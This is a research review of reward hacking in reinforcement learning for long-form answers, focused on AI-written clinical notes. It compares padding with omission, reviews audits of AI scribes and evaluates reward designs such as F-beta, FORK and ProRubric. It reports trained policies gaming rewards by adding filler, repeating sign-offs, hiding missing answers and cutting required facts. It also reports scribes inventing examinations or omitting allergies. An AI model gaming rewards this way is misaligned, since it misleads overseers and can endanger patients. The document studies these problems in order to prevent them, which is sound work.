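The findings conflict less when sorted by what readers had besides the text. A nurse reading a patient note, for example, might have the patient's full chart, a template or training that says what a note should include, or only the note. The table shows what each kind of reader could plausibly detect. It is mostly inference, since none of these studies gave the same readers the same texts with and without a source or a template.

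| The reader has | Unneeded text | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source document | Easy to see, though its value may be debatable | The reader can check each sentence against the source | The reader can find them, but has to search the whole source |
| A template or expertise | Easy to see | The reader can catch those that conflict with what they know | The reader can catch those that the template or training covers |
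| Only the output | Visible if it is repetitive or off the subject | Hard to detect if plausible | Almost undetectable unless the text contains a clue |

Human readers miss many omissions even when they have the source document. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare AI-written medical summaries with their sources and highlight any important content that was missing. In the 38 of 75 reviews done without assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. They were looking for omissions, so someone reading a summary in the course of ordinary work would probably find fewer.

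In the other 37 reviews, software marked source sentences it classified as important and missing. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of the omissions in these reviews, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Together, the clinicians' highlights and the software's marks covered 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

Checking for omissions takes more work than checking for false statements because the source is usually longer than the summary. In one of the datasets Bedi and colleagues used, which covered hospital stays, the average source had 115 sentences and the average summary about 17. A reader checking for false statements would have to look up 17 sentences in the source, while a reader checking for omissions would have to go through 115, decide which ones matter, and look for those in the summary. This would make false statements easier to catch, but the study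 reports no comparable human detection rate for them.

The 50.4% also depends on what counts as an omission. A language model labelled the omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide to what was important. Two clinicians independently labelled a sample and did not fully agree with each other or with the model. On notes of short medical visits, the F1 score for agreement on omissions was 0.72 between the two clinicians and 0.66 between the clinicians and the model.

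The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues had the patient's message and their medical training, so they could judge both what was wrong in a reply and what a good reply should include. That may be why they caught omissions and false statements at similar rates. But this explanation is after the fact, and inattention would explain the result about as well.

Expertise helps reviewers notice missing material only as far as experts agree on what should be there. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software proposed 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed them. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful, but both agreed on only 71 of those, about half, even though they did not have to find the gaps themselves.

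A written form could help more than expertise alone, because it turns a missing fact into a visible blank. If every handover note has a heading for allergies, and the writer must enter "none known" when there are none, a blank under that heading is suspicious. The next nurse then has a reason to assume the worst until someone has checked, which is the response the economic argument supports. An omitted allergy could be as easy to see as a padded paragraph, but the form doesn't help readers notice a missing fact that has no heading.

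The asymmetry is probably strongest for readers who see only the output, as many chatbot users do. They can see padding, but they ask because they don't know the answer, so they have little basis for noticing that part of it is missing.

Readers can sometimes notice an omission from clues in the surrounding text. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words that the text itself could reveal. They caught an average of 61.8%, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. For example, if "no" is missing from "there is no evidence of fracture", the sentence may contradict the rest of the report. If a report never mentions a finding at all, readers have no such clue.

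False statements can also be hard to catch without a source. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which two physicians judged, without source documents, whether medical texts contained an error. One physician judged 81% of the texts correctly and the other 69%. These figures include correct decisions about texts with no errors, so they cannot be compared directly with the share of omissions that people catch. But they show that trained readers can often detect a false statement from the text alone.

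Readers can notice an addition without objecting to it. Anyone who read GPT-4o's replies could see the flattery, yet users' ratings had probably helped to encourage it. People may also like a longer answer because the extra text makes it look thorough. A rater who has only the output could therefore reward obvious padding as well as omissions that are hard to see.

Raters who compare two answers to the same question are slightly better off, because each answer gives them a rough idea of what the other should contain. If one note gives the allergy and the other does not, the rater can see the difference without the chart. This should make omissions easier to catch early in training, while the policy's drafts still vary. Once the policy leaves the allergy out of nearly every draft, both notes in a pair will usually lack it, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. No experiment described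 here tests this, but a simple one could show raters pairs in which one or both answers lack the same required fact and ask what is missing.

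## Which kind does more damage to the task

How easily readers notice an exploit and how much harm it does are separate questions. One simple argument for expecting removal to do more harm is that readers who have only the output cannot recover what the policy deleted, whereas padding only adds reading time if they can pick out the honest text.

### What a later reader can restore

Information theory gives a precise version of this argument. *Mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, in bits. Let $X$ be the facts about a patient, $Y$ the handover note, and $Z$ anything that someone makes from the note alone, such as a summary, a corrected version or a treatment decision. The *data-processing inequality* is

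$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Working on the note cannot produce more information about the patient than the note already contained. The inequality holds as long as $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$.

Suppose the next nurse knows that the patient has exactly one of four equally likely allergies. Identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information, which a reliable note naming the allergy supplies. If a shortened note omits the allergy and contains no other clue to it, the note supplies 0 bits, and so does any summary or rewrite of it. A language model asked to fill the gap could write "allergic to penicillin", but it would be right only one time in four.

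Deleting the sentences about visiting hours and handwashing from the padded note leaves the honest note, so by the same inequality the honest note cannot contain more information about the patient than the padded one. The added sentences have nothing to do with the patient, so the two notes contain the same amount. The nurse can make any decision from the padded note that she could have made from the honest one. The cut note is missing three facts that the honest note stated correctly, and editing cannot recover them.

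However, the cut note has also lost the honest note's two errors, one of them an out-of-date dose, while the padded note still has both. If the nurse would have given the old dose, the cut note might be safer. The inequality limits how much a reader can learn from a note, but it doesn't measure what happens to the patient, because a bit of information about an allergy counts the same as a bit about which bed the patient prefers.

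Deleting a sentence from a note doesn't always remove the fact, because the note may repeat it elsewhere. In the complete notes that Fox and colleagues used to test judges, 51.6% of the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong appeared more than once. An omission can also convey information. If a policy omits the allergy line only when the patient has no allergies, a nurse who knows this can tell that a missing line means no allergies.

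### Sources, false claims and limited reading time

Omitting material no longer does more damage than padding if the reader can get the facts another way. A nurse who can open the chart or ask the patient can find an omitted allergy, provided she realizes that she needs to look. A chatbot user can ask a follow-up question. In these cases an omission takes up the reader's time, as padding does.

In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), two AI scribes wrote notes of simulated consultations in which an interpreter had made 20 errors. Of the ten errors in interpreting patients' speech, eight reached one scribe's notes and all ten reached the other's. For the ten errors in interpreting clinicians' speech, the counts were only three and two, probably because the clinician's original words were in the language of the note and the scribes could use them instead of the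 interpreter's version.

Six of the interpreter's nine omissions survived with one scribe and seven with the other, while only one of four additions survived with each. This fits the recoverability argument, but the counts are tiny, and the difference might come from who was speaking when each error occurred.

The argument also fails when the added material is false and looks like the rest. Suppose a padded note names the patient's real allergy and a second one, picked at random from the other three. Nothing in the note shows which is real, so the nurse cannot recover the accurate text by removing the false allergy. She is left with two equally likely possibilities, which means 1 of the 2 bits of information is lost even though the policy deleted nothing.

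That calculation assumes she knows one of the allergies is invented. If she trusts the note, a false statement can leave her worse off than no statement. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe recorded a patient's allergy to prawns as "nil known". A reader might have asked about a blank, but "nil known" gives them no reason to ask.

Padding can also keep a reader from reaching a fact that is in the text. The padded handover note has eight correct required facts among 20 sentences. If they are scattered at random and the nurse has time for only ten sentences, she will read four of them on average, compared with five in the cut note. She would have to read at least 13 sentences of the padded note to expect more than five. She can go back for the remaining facts later, but they will come too late for any decision she has already made.

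Some evidence suggests that AI-written notes have this problem. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) found that a scribe's notes were longer than the doctors' own in most sections, but had more substantive information only in the sections on signs and plans. The scribe's notes also recorded fewer symptom variables, so longer notes can still be less complete. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) cites studies that found older, template-based software produced more bloated notes with a lower signal-to-noise ratio. These findings make it plausible that padding buries facts, but they don't establish how often clinicians miss a fact because of it.

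### When space runs out

If the output has a length limit, padding can force required content out. With a limit of ten sentences, each sentence about visiting hours takes the place of one about the patient. Similarly, in the chemistry experiment, unnecessary tool calls used up the policy's allowance before it could answer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this kind of trade-off in general terms. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Limited resources impose the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. An agent maximizes a proxy that counts only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. Each attribute $k$ has a minimum, $b_k$.

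Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state $s^*$, then every attribute $k$ that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum, $s^*_k = b_k$. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so $s^*$ would not be the final state.

They illustrate the model with a recommendation service. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best allocation is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the agent ends up with about 7.1 on each of those two and nothing on the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while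 total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

The first theorem doesn't guarantee a bad outcome, because an attribute may be tolerable at its minimum. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level $u$. The set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one uncounted attribute must also have a low enough minimum. Diminishing returns, with some further technical assumptions, are enough for compactness.

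For the handover note, the attributes could be the amount of useful detail on each of the ten facts, and the resource could be space. Suppose the reward covers six of the facts and keeps rising as the note gives more detail on them. The policy will then learn to add detail on those six and leave out information about the other four to make room.

The theorems don't apply exactly to text. The reward from a rubric stops increasing once the policy has met every criterion, so training can stop favoring additions before the other facts are gone. Without a length limit, the note has room for all ten facts. Recall also can't fall below zero, although missing facts can have severe consequences for the patient.

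Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that must leave the uncounted attributes unchanged. If the proxy values the counted attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this constraint is hard to enforce when the uncounted attributes are numerous and unknown.

Some commercial AI scribes seem to write summaries of a fixed length. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven products the same eight recorded consultations. The summaries of a consultation lasting about 5 minutes and one lasting about 11 were similar in length. A fixed length could cause a scribe to omit content from the longer consultation. However, longer summaries did not have significantly fewer errors overall or significantly fewer serious errors, so there is no direct evidence that limited length caused the errors.

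### What omissions cost in medical notes

Medical notes provide some of the best figures on the cost of omissions, because reviewers can compare each note with the consultation. In Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, a comparison of earlier audits puts omissions at between 54% and 86.3% of all errors:

- Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had residents read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes. Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. This is a separate study from the simulation with drafted replies to patients.
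- Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated consultations to five products. Omissions were 76.3% of errors.
- Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, tested a general-purpose model that is now old. Omissions were 86.3% of errors.

The more common kind of error doesn't necessarily do more harm. Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate each error from 1 to 5, where an average of 4 or more meant the error could delay a diagnosis, affect treatment or do worse. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written notes, and called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Some of the figures below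 are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Type of error | Share of errors | Share that were serious | Share of all serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | Omissions | 84% | 5% | 60% |
| Draper and colleagues | False statements | 16% | 18% | 40% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Omissions | 90% | 17% | 77% |
| Asgari and colleagues | False statements | 10% | 44% | 23% |

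In both studies, a false statement was about three times as likely to be serious as an omission. But omissions were so much more common that they made up most of the serious errors. Which kind did more damage therefore depends on whether damage is counted per error or in total.

The second study's totals are less certain because Asgari and colleagues counted omitted sentences in the transcripts and false sentences in the notes, which are different units. The authors also had ties to a company that sells such products. Neither study measured how many errors a doctor would have caught before signing. If doctors catch false statements more easily, omissions would account for an even larger share of the serious errors that remain.

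These figures are also a poor measure of padding, because both studies counted false statements as errors but not true, unneeded text. Draper and colleagues did find that the summaries scored worst on succinctness and organization in a separate quality rating, so there was probably some padding, but they didn't estimate how much harm it did. Of the three audits, the one by Biro and colleagues had a category for irrelevant or misplaced text, which made up 6% of one product's errors and 25% of the other's.

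### A census of three products

For *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model searched each note 12 times for possible errors. It proposed 13,678 and rated 5,898 as important enough to review. Two models then tried to refute each of those, a third settled disagreements, and 618 remained.

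Nearly a third of the notes (31.3%) had at least one surviving error. A physician among the authors confirmed 20 of 21 randomly sampled errors, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample. Some errors are counted more than once in the 618 because different searches could find the same one.

The researchers graded 617 of these findings for severity:

| Grade | Meaning | Findings |
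|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would plausibly change clinical action or safety | 476 (77%) |
| Supporting | Makes the record worse without changing what happens next | 140 (23%) |
| Peripheral | No plausible consequence | 1 |

The two clinicians regraded 32 findings without seeing the original grades. They agreed exactly on 25 and were never more than one grade away. All the consultations were simulated, so the grades estimate possible harm to patients.

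The census also sorted most of the findings into 17 clusters. In the clusters classed as omissions, 154 of 180 findings (86%) were critical, compared with 166 of 196 (85%) in those classed as additions. The census had already discarded most minor errors, which may explain why its results differ from those of the two studies in which omissions were much less likely to be serious. The results suggest that an omission important enough to pass a strict review is about as dangerous as an invented statement.

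However, the clusters mix omissions and fabrications. The largest, with 111 findings on allergies and medication, is classed as omission, but 20 of its findings came from the search for fabrications. In one note, a scribe recorded a prescription but left out the allergy status the patient had given. In another, the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

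Other additions were just as serious. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none was possible, and all 42 of these findings were critical. Of the 53 findings in which a scribe omitted the doctor's stated diagnosis, 52 were critical, although all of them came from one product.

Omissions made up 23.1% of all the census's findings, compared with 29.3% for additions and 33.5% for facts recorded wrongly. This is partly because the strict review upheld 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions and 24.6% of those from the search for fabrications. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the review had rejected 10 because the note stated the fact somewhere else.

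To test how much the standard mattered, the researchers had one of the reviewing models judge 1,295 candidates again with a more lenient instruction. It upheld 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. But omissions still made up only 28.2% of those it upheld, and they were only 31.1% of the sample. So the search, the products and the consultations must account for part of the difference from earlier audits.

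The results are closer when compared by the share of notes with omissions. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission. In an earlier pilot that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reported accidental omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes.

### Causes other than reward training

These audits show what damage omissions might do if a policy learned to make them, but none shows that reward training caused the omissions. They examined finished products or prompted models and didn't compare a model before and after training with a particular reward.

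Several other causes are at least as plausible. Asgari and colleagues saw error counts change without any reward training. When they added new instructions on style and detail to the prompt for one set of 25 consultations, major omissions fell from 24 to 10. When they had the model extract a list of facts before writing each note, major omissions rose to 47 and major false statements rose from 4 to 25.

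A scribe sometimes omits information because it never received it. In the general-practice study, doctors often didn't say their examination findings aloud in enough detail for the scribe to record them. In the study of medication histories, adding video to the audio removed almost all the omissions. The errors that remained among the 2,160 data points were mostly false entries (36, compared with 10 omissions).

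People also leave facts out when they write notes. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, and 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. A high share of omissions is therefore not by itself a sign of reward hacking. Notes are supposed to be shorter than conversations, and anyone who shortens a text can leave out something that should have been kept.

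### Additions that ruined the task

Additive exploits have sometimes made a policy fail its task completely. The chemistry policy almost never gave an answer, and the maths policy added an unrelated solved problem that hid the lack of one. Both examples fit the recoverability argument, because the additions did damage by crowding out required content or hiding its absence.

The medical model trained on rubrics is a better counterexample, because judges who didn't see the rubric found its answers more complete but worse overall. The damage came with added text, which brought more errors, rather than with missing required content. A patient who can't tell the true claims from the false ones can't recover a reliable answer from the longer one.

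Removal can also be fairly harmless. The all-or-nothing factuality reward removed mostly false claims from biographies. It removed mostly supported claims from answers about a supplied document, but a user who still had the document could look them up.

No published study appears to have induced both kinds of exploit in the same model and compared which does more damage. The experiments on maths steps and audio questions came close, since different rewards pushed outputs in opposite directions, but the researchers did not compare the harm to readers.

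A direct test could train two copies of one model, one with a reward that favours padding and one with a reward that favours omission. The researchers would need to match the copies, for example by how much reward each had gained over the honest baseline. Otherwise, they might compare a mild case of one exploit with an extreme case of the other. Nurses could then make treatment decisions from the resulting notes, under time pressure and without it. Some of them should also have the patient's chart, because if the recoverability argument is right, the chart would reduce the harm from omissions much more than the harm from padding.

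## Reward designs that protect required content

Rewarding recall alone led models to add material, while rewarding factual precision alone gave them an incentive to cut required facts or add safe filler. A reward that combines recall with useful precision can discourage both exploits, but only if the grader can check the output against what it should contain.

### How the weight decides which exploit pays

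A common way to combine the two is the $F_\beta$ score, a general form of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is useful precision and $R$ is recall. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives F1, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. The three handover notes score as follows:

| Version | Recall | Useful precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
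| Padded | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Cut | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The honest note scores highest under both F1 and F2, but the cut note comes second under F1 and the padded note comes second under F2. If a policy's drafts for some prompt were all either padded or cut, F1 would reinforce the cut ones and F2 the padded ones. The padded and cut notes score equally when $\beta$ is about 1.41.

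The formula also shows when a single sentence is worth adding. Suppose a note makes $T$ claims, $U$ of them useful, and the task requires $M$ facts, with each useful claim supplying one of them. Then

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,U}{\beta^2 M + T}$$

and a new claim with probability $q$ of being useful raises the expected score only if

$$q > \frac{F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

For the honest note, this threshold is 0.40 under F1 and 0.16 under F2. A sentence about visiting hours falls below both, so including it lowers the score. A half-remembered dose with a 50% chance of being right is above both, so including it raises the expected score, whereas deleting it would raise the expected plain ratio of supported claims. As $\beta$ grows, the threshold approaches zero and the reward approaches pure recall.

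Under this rule, F1 penalizes a wrong dose no more than a sentence about visiting hours, so it encourages the policy to state a dose that is as likely to be wrong as right. Where false statements are dangerous, the reward needs an extra penalty for them.

An experiment on video captions shows how the weighting of precision and recall in a reward affects training. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with different rewards. The original model's captions had 31.4% precision and 38.8% recall on the DREAM-1K test. Rewarding precision alone raised precision to 43.1% but lowered recall to 34.6%. Rewarding recall alone raised precision to 36.4% and recall to 39.9%. The full reward, with 70% of the weight on precision, raised precision to 48.2% but lowered recall to 36.3%.

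How much weight a reward should give coverage depends partly on which errors people can catch later. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to list the instructions another model is following from that model's internal activations. Its reward gives coverage a weight of 1.0 and invented instructions a weight of 0.4, because an auditor can see an invented instruction but not a missing one. The reward also penalizes lists with more than 1.5 times or less than half the true number of instructions.

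### How the FORK reward works

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, apply $F_\beta$ to rubric-based training. Their reward, FORK, needs a precision term for answers that have no reference list of claims, and it builds one from the rubric:

1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The grader checks each criterion in the rubric. The weighted share that the response meets is its recall.
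3. The grader identifies the units that contribute to each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, which its matching units share equally.
4. The grader sets a minimum credit for that response. Units that reach it count as necessary.
5. The grader checks the facts in each unit, and a single error fails the whole unit.
6. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the $F_\beta$ score of precision and recall.

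In symbols, if $m_{ji}$ is 1 when unit $i$ contributes to criterion $j$ and $K_j$ is the number of units that do, then unit $i$ has credit $c_i$ and the response has precision $P$:

$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\, C_i$$

$N_i$ is 1 if $c_i$ reaches the minimum, $C_i$ is 1 if the unit is factually correct, and $n$ is the number of units.

Suppose a handover note gives the allergy once and the current dose in four separate sentences, and each fact has its own criterion. The allergy sentence gets 1 point, each dose sentence gets 0.25, and a sentence about visiting hours gets 0. If a sentence needs at least 0.5 points to count as necessary, none of the dose sentences would count, although the nurse needs one of them. The prompt that Ryu and colleagues published has the grader also look for repeats among the necessary units, so with a minimum of 0.25,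 the first dose sentence counts and the three repeats do not.

The credit system is used because language models are poor at judging necessity directly. The grader used in training correlated at 0.70 with the majority view of three frontier models on factual correctness, but only 0.53 on necessity. To test the credit system, the researchers deleted units from 40 responses, starting with those the system rated unnecessary. Recall barely fell until 40% of the units were gone. When the grader judged necessity directly instead, recall fell gradually as they deleted the units it had rated unnecessary.

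### What FORK changed in training

Ryu and colleagues trained the same small model as Mahmoud and colleagues on the same collection of rubrics, RubricHub. GPT-5.4 judged the results. Win rates are the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. Lengths appear to be in characters.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate, RubricHub-Medical | Win rate, HealthBench |
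|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The paper's main gains, from 10.6% to 68.0% and from 22.1% to 74.1%, are measured against OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training. The standard coverage reward did even worse than OnlineRubrics. In one answer, the policy trained on that reward wrote a friendly sign-off, began answering the question again, and repeated this until it reached the length limit.

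FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the standard reward, but recall was 3.2 percentage points lower. Raising $\beta$, which gives recall more weight, to 1.25 brought recall back to 35.8%, with precision at 49.0% and answers still 2.1 times shorter than the standard reward's. With $\beta = 2$, precision fell to 43.6% and recall did not improve further, at 35.5%. Ryu and colleagues do not determine the best value of $\beta$.

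Replacing F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a simple average raised precision to 55.3% but lowered recall to 26.2%. A simple average lets high precision make up for missing content. The cut handover note scores 0.75 under the average, close to the honest note's 0.80, but 0.67 under F1.

The study also tests giving absence-based criteria more weight, which Mahmoud and colleagues had left for future work. This hardly helped, as answers still averaged 9,106 characters and the win rate was 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, that every part be necessary and every claim correct, gave a win rate of 4.3%. This is probably because a long answer can fail such a criterion only once, so further unneeded sentences don't lower its score, whereas under FORK each one lowers precision.

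The win rates probably overstate FORK's performance somewhat, because they come from the judging instructions of Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour short, accurate answers over long ones with errors. Under a different set of instructions, FORK had a win rate of 84.8% on RubricHub-Medical, but the researchers did not report the coverage rewards' results under those instructions. A reward based on the grader's overall preference won almost as often as FORK, so FORK's clearest advantage over that reward is its higher recall.

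Results on science questions were similar, but coverage fell more on one test. On ResearchQA, which was not in the training data, FORK with $\beta = 1.25$ had a win rate of 67.1%, against 16.1% for the standard reward, but its recall was lower, at 58.9% instead of 64.4%.

### Rewarding detail without a list

Some rewards try to protect detail without any list of required content. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give long factual answers with the reward

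$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The researchers trained with different combinations of them and averaged the results over six tests:

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
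|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The number of supported claims rose during this stage, although the researchers warn that a precision reward encourages short answers. The policy had started the stage with only 17.5 supported claims, after a round of supervised training. The falling win rate suggests that the policy added filler, and the researchers found that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. The detail term made this worse because general statements are easy to get right and still count as detail.

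The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but giving the detail term more weight pushed it below 50% again. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded the number of claims directly. A count of supported claims is a poor substitute for recall because an allergy and a remark about handwashing count equally.

This relevance term also gives only one verdict on the whole answer, so an answer that beats the original model's can still lack a required fact, particularly if the original answer lacked it too. Amatya and colleagues found no substantial gain from FactGRPO, a reward of this form, in a much shorter run.

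### Claim-level F1 for clinical notes

When the output summarizes a source, a grader can take the list of required content from that source. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this with doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o extracted the claims from each conversation once, before training, and the researchers stored them.

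In each round, the policy wrote three notes on a conversation. The grader measured the share of listed claims that each note contained and the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. The reward was the F1 score of these two shares, scaled from 0 to 10.

| Test | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations | Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
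| Held-out conversations | After training | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench | Before training | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench | After training | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |

Precision and recall both improved, including on ACI-Bench, a set of consultations that the policy had not trained on. A version that gave no reward to notes with an F1 below 0.6 reached similar scores in two passes through the data instead of three. However, the same kind of grading produced both the scores and the reward, and the trained policy's notes still lacked about 30% of the listed claims. Some of those claims may have been too minor to belong in a note.

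The precision term measures factual precision, so a true but useless detail from the conversation counts in the policy's favour. There is no sign that the policy exploited this heavily. When GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training, it more often preferred the trained model's notes for both brevity and completeness, and it found fewer omissions in them. The training set had only about 800 conversations, so the policy might still learn to exploit the weakness in a longer run.

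### Criteria that must hold together

Recall also has a weakness, because a policy can make up for a missing critical fact with several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in medical advice and proposes a remedy, ProRubric, which sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. The groups follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group's weight is added to the score only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

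Suppose the handover rubric gives one point out of ten each for the allergy, the current dose and the pending blood result. Under a weighted sum, leaving out the allergy lowers the reward by 0.1. If the three facts are grouped so that they earn points only when all are present, leaving out the allergy lowers the reward by 0.3 when the note includes the other two. But if the note already lacks one of the three, leaving out the other two doesn't lower the reward any further, so grouping can also weaken the protection of required content.

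Before training anything, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

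Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowered the reward no more than rewording did, and naming one extra item added eight times what the deletion took away. ProRubric penalized the deletion more, but naming an extra item still fully offset the penalty.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with these rewards. They measured coverage of detailed rubrics and "appropriateness", the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. These criteria include whether an urgent referral is clear or buried in other text. With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With ProRubric, coverage was 35.0 and appropriateness was 36.8.

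Halving the length limit in the weighted sum made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them raised appropriateness to 34.9. Having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7, about as high as ProRubric's score.

That last result is surprising because judges in Fox and colleagues' work still missed omissions when they gave a single score, even with a list of facts. However, the notes in that work differed by one planted omission, while these medical answers differed in many ways at once.

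ProRubric reduced the damage but did not prevent it. After training with it, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before, and their appropriateness score stayed well below the original model's. Supervised training on example answers from the same collection scored higher, at 66.3. A language model scored all the answers, so clinicians might rank them differently.

### What happens when the list or the grader is wrong

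Every design with a recall term needs a list of required content, and a precision term makes gaps in that list more harmful. Suppose the handover rubric contains nine of the ten required facts and omits the allergy, which the honest note states correctly. Seven of the note's ten sentences are useful under this rubric, and its F1 is 0.74. Deleting the allergy sentence raises F1 to 0.78. The deletion would not change a plain rubric coverage score, so the precision term creates a removing exploit here. FORK has this weakness because it gives no credit to a sentence that matches no criterion.

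Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by giving half credit to true claims that are missing from their reference list. In this example, giving half credit in the precision term would reduce the gain from deleting the allergy from about 0.04 to 0.01. It would also reduce the penalty for padding, raising the padded note's F1 from 0.53 to 0.72, above the cut note's. Gao and colleagues cap the recall credit from unlisted claims in their own reward. Without the cap, their model could raise its recall score by adding correct but redundant details.

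The list's completeness depends on its source. Models can list the facts in a transcript almost completely, but when Chen, Chen and colleagues had a model write answer keys without a source text, the keys contained only about half of the acceptable answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its checklist from verified facts in the original model's responses. This avoids penalizing a policy for omitting facts it never learned, but the checklist will also lack any fact that the original model always left out.

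The grader also has to check each item correctly, and it tends to err by giving too much credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that in at most 3.1% of cases, the training grader rejected a criterion that a stronger grader accepted. In nearly all their disagreements, the training grader gave credit that the stronger grader did not. The training grader's measure of recall is therefore likely to be too high, which hides omissions.

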